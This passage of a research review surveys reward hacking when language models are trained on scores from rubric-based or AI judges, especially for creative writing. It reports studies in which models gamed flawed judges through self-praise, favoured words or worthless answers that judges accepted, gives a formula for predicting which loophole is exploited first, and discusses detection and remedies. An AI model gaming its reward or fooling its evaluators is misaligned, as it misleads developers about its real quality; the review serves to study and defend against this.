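On real stories, it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better writing or a flaw in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a known flaw to a rubric-based judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on instruction following and health advice, not creative writing.

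The reward was the judge's ordinary score, plus 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. The four features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. A response with an ordinary score of 0.4 could therefore get 0.9 if it contained praise for itself.

The model exploited the flaw in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. Its reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. After training on health advice with the bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before training. It also scored 3.3 on WritingBench, compared with 4.1 for the model trained without the bonus, though neither had trained on that benchmark's tasks.

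The bonus was the same size for every feature, but exploitation began after 91 and 116 training steps for the chosen words and after 460 and 478 for self-praise. The researchers found that exploitation started earlier when a feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad ones, so ordinary training discouraged it at first. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases. If it holds for fiction, a judge's bias toward rich vocabulary would be especially easy to exploit, because good stories often use it already.

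### Predicting which weakness comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict exploitation before training. They used mathematics problems and judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:".

Their prediction combines how often the starting model produces a pattern with how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

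exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time receives about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time receives about 2.3. The first should therefore become common earlier, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

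The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. All 12 runs used hard problems, where the model seldom finds a correct answer, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward.

The researchers had first taught the model these patterns because it almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses). They also trained it without a penalty for drift. The runs therefore show which weakness a model exploits first, but not how often models exploit such weaknesses in practice.

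The same calculation might work for stories. A developer could count how often a model writes strings of ornate metaphors and check how much the judge overrates them. But exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first. Pure nonsense could likewise be too rare to matter at first, then develop gradually from overwritten prose.

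### Where GPT's taste for nonsense came from

Heilig suggested that GPT models rate ornate nonsense highly because companies use models to judge each other's work during development. The experiments above make part of this plausible. Training on a judge's scores can fill a model's responses with words the judge prefers, and a model that wrote gibberish got the highest WritingBench score in Jia and colleagues' paper. The preference for ornate nonsense also persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, as it might if each version had learnt from an earlier one.

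However, Heilig tested how models rate writing, and the training loop changes how they write. A model that has learnt to write ornate prose will not necessarily rate it highly. His explanation applies more directly if a developer trains new judges on old judges' ratings, or if learning to write in a style also changes how a model rates that style.

Other explanations fit the ratings just as well. A model could learn from web text to associate literary vocabulary with quality, before anyone trains it on a judge's scores. Human ratings could also be the source, because pseudo-profound sentences impress people to some extent too, and a reward model trained on people's choices could learn the same weakness.

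Alibaba's and Tencent's papers show that large developers have trained writing models on the scores of reward models and judges, but they are not evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-5. Heilig's experiments can't settle the question either, because he tested only finished models. A better test would be to give his passages to three versions of one model, saved after training on web text, after instruction tuning and after training on a judge's scores. If the preference appeared only in the last version, that would strongly support his explanation. Outside researchers could run this test on an open model whose developer has released all three versions.

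### Which remedies have worked

The most direct remedy is to collect new human ratings during training, so that people can correct the judge as the model's writing changes. The creative writing experiments above used human ratings mainly to build the judge before training and to check the final model. Li and colleagues' results suggest that expert ratings make a better judge, and DivLM's evaluation shows that readers can spot a failure that semantic distance doesn't detect. Neither shows how much collecting new ratings during training would help.

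A separate judge can reveal when a model is exploiting the training judge, if the two judges don't share the same weakness. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, grade the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another developer, and track the gap between their scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use three leading models as judges and count a criterion as met only if all three agree. They checked these judges against medical and science graders, not readers of fiction. The high WritingBench score for gibberish shows that an outside evaluator is not enough by itself.

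Diversity rewards that also require some minimum quality have the best direct evidence on stories. Besides DivLM, a method called DARLING rewards both quality and diversity. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes it as improving usefulness and novelty on tasks that include creative writing. These rewards make outputs less alike, but they don't correct a judge's bias toward certain kinds of prose.

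Using several judges in the reward helps only as far as their errors differ. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four judges with unrelated style preferences would raise the gain in quality from 1.25 points to 1.58. If all four shared a preference, the gain would stay at 1.25. Asking one judge repeatedly has the same limitation. When Jia and colleagues required a text to win two votes by their pairwise judge instead of one, the model's score on their own evaluator rose only from 3.84 to 3.86. Yang and colleagues' method instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. This could make a single criterion harder to exploit, but not a preference that affects the judge's verdict on every criterion.

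Early stopping means ending training before quality falls. Stopping after a fixed number of steps would not have worked in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, where exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. They built an AI agent that looks for signs of exploitation in the training records, without access to the judge's ordinary score. In the six runs with exploitation, the agent's estimate of when it began was off by an average of 20 steps. The planted flaws, such as self-praise or a set of favoured words, were easy to describe. A gradual decline in the originality of a model's stories would probably be harder to notice, and a developer would still need readers to decide when it had begun.
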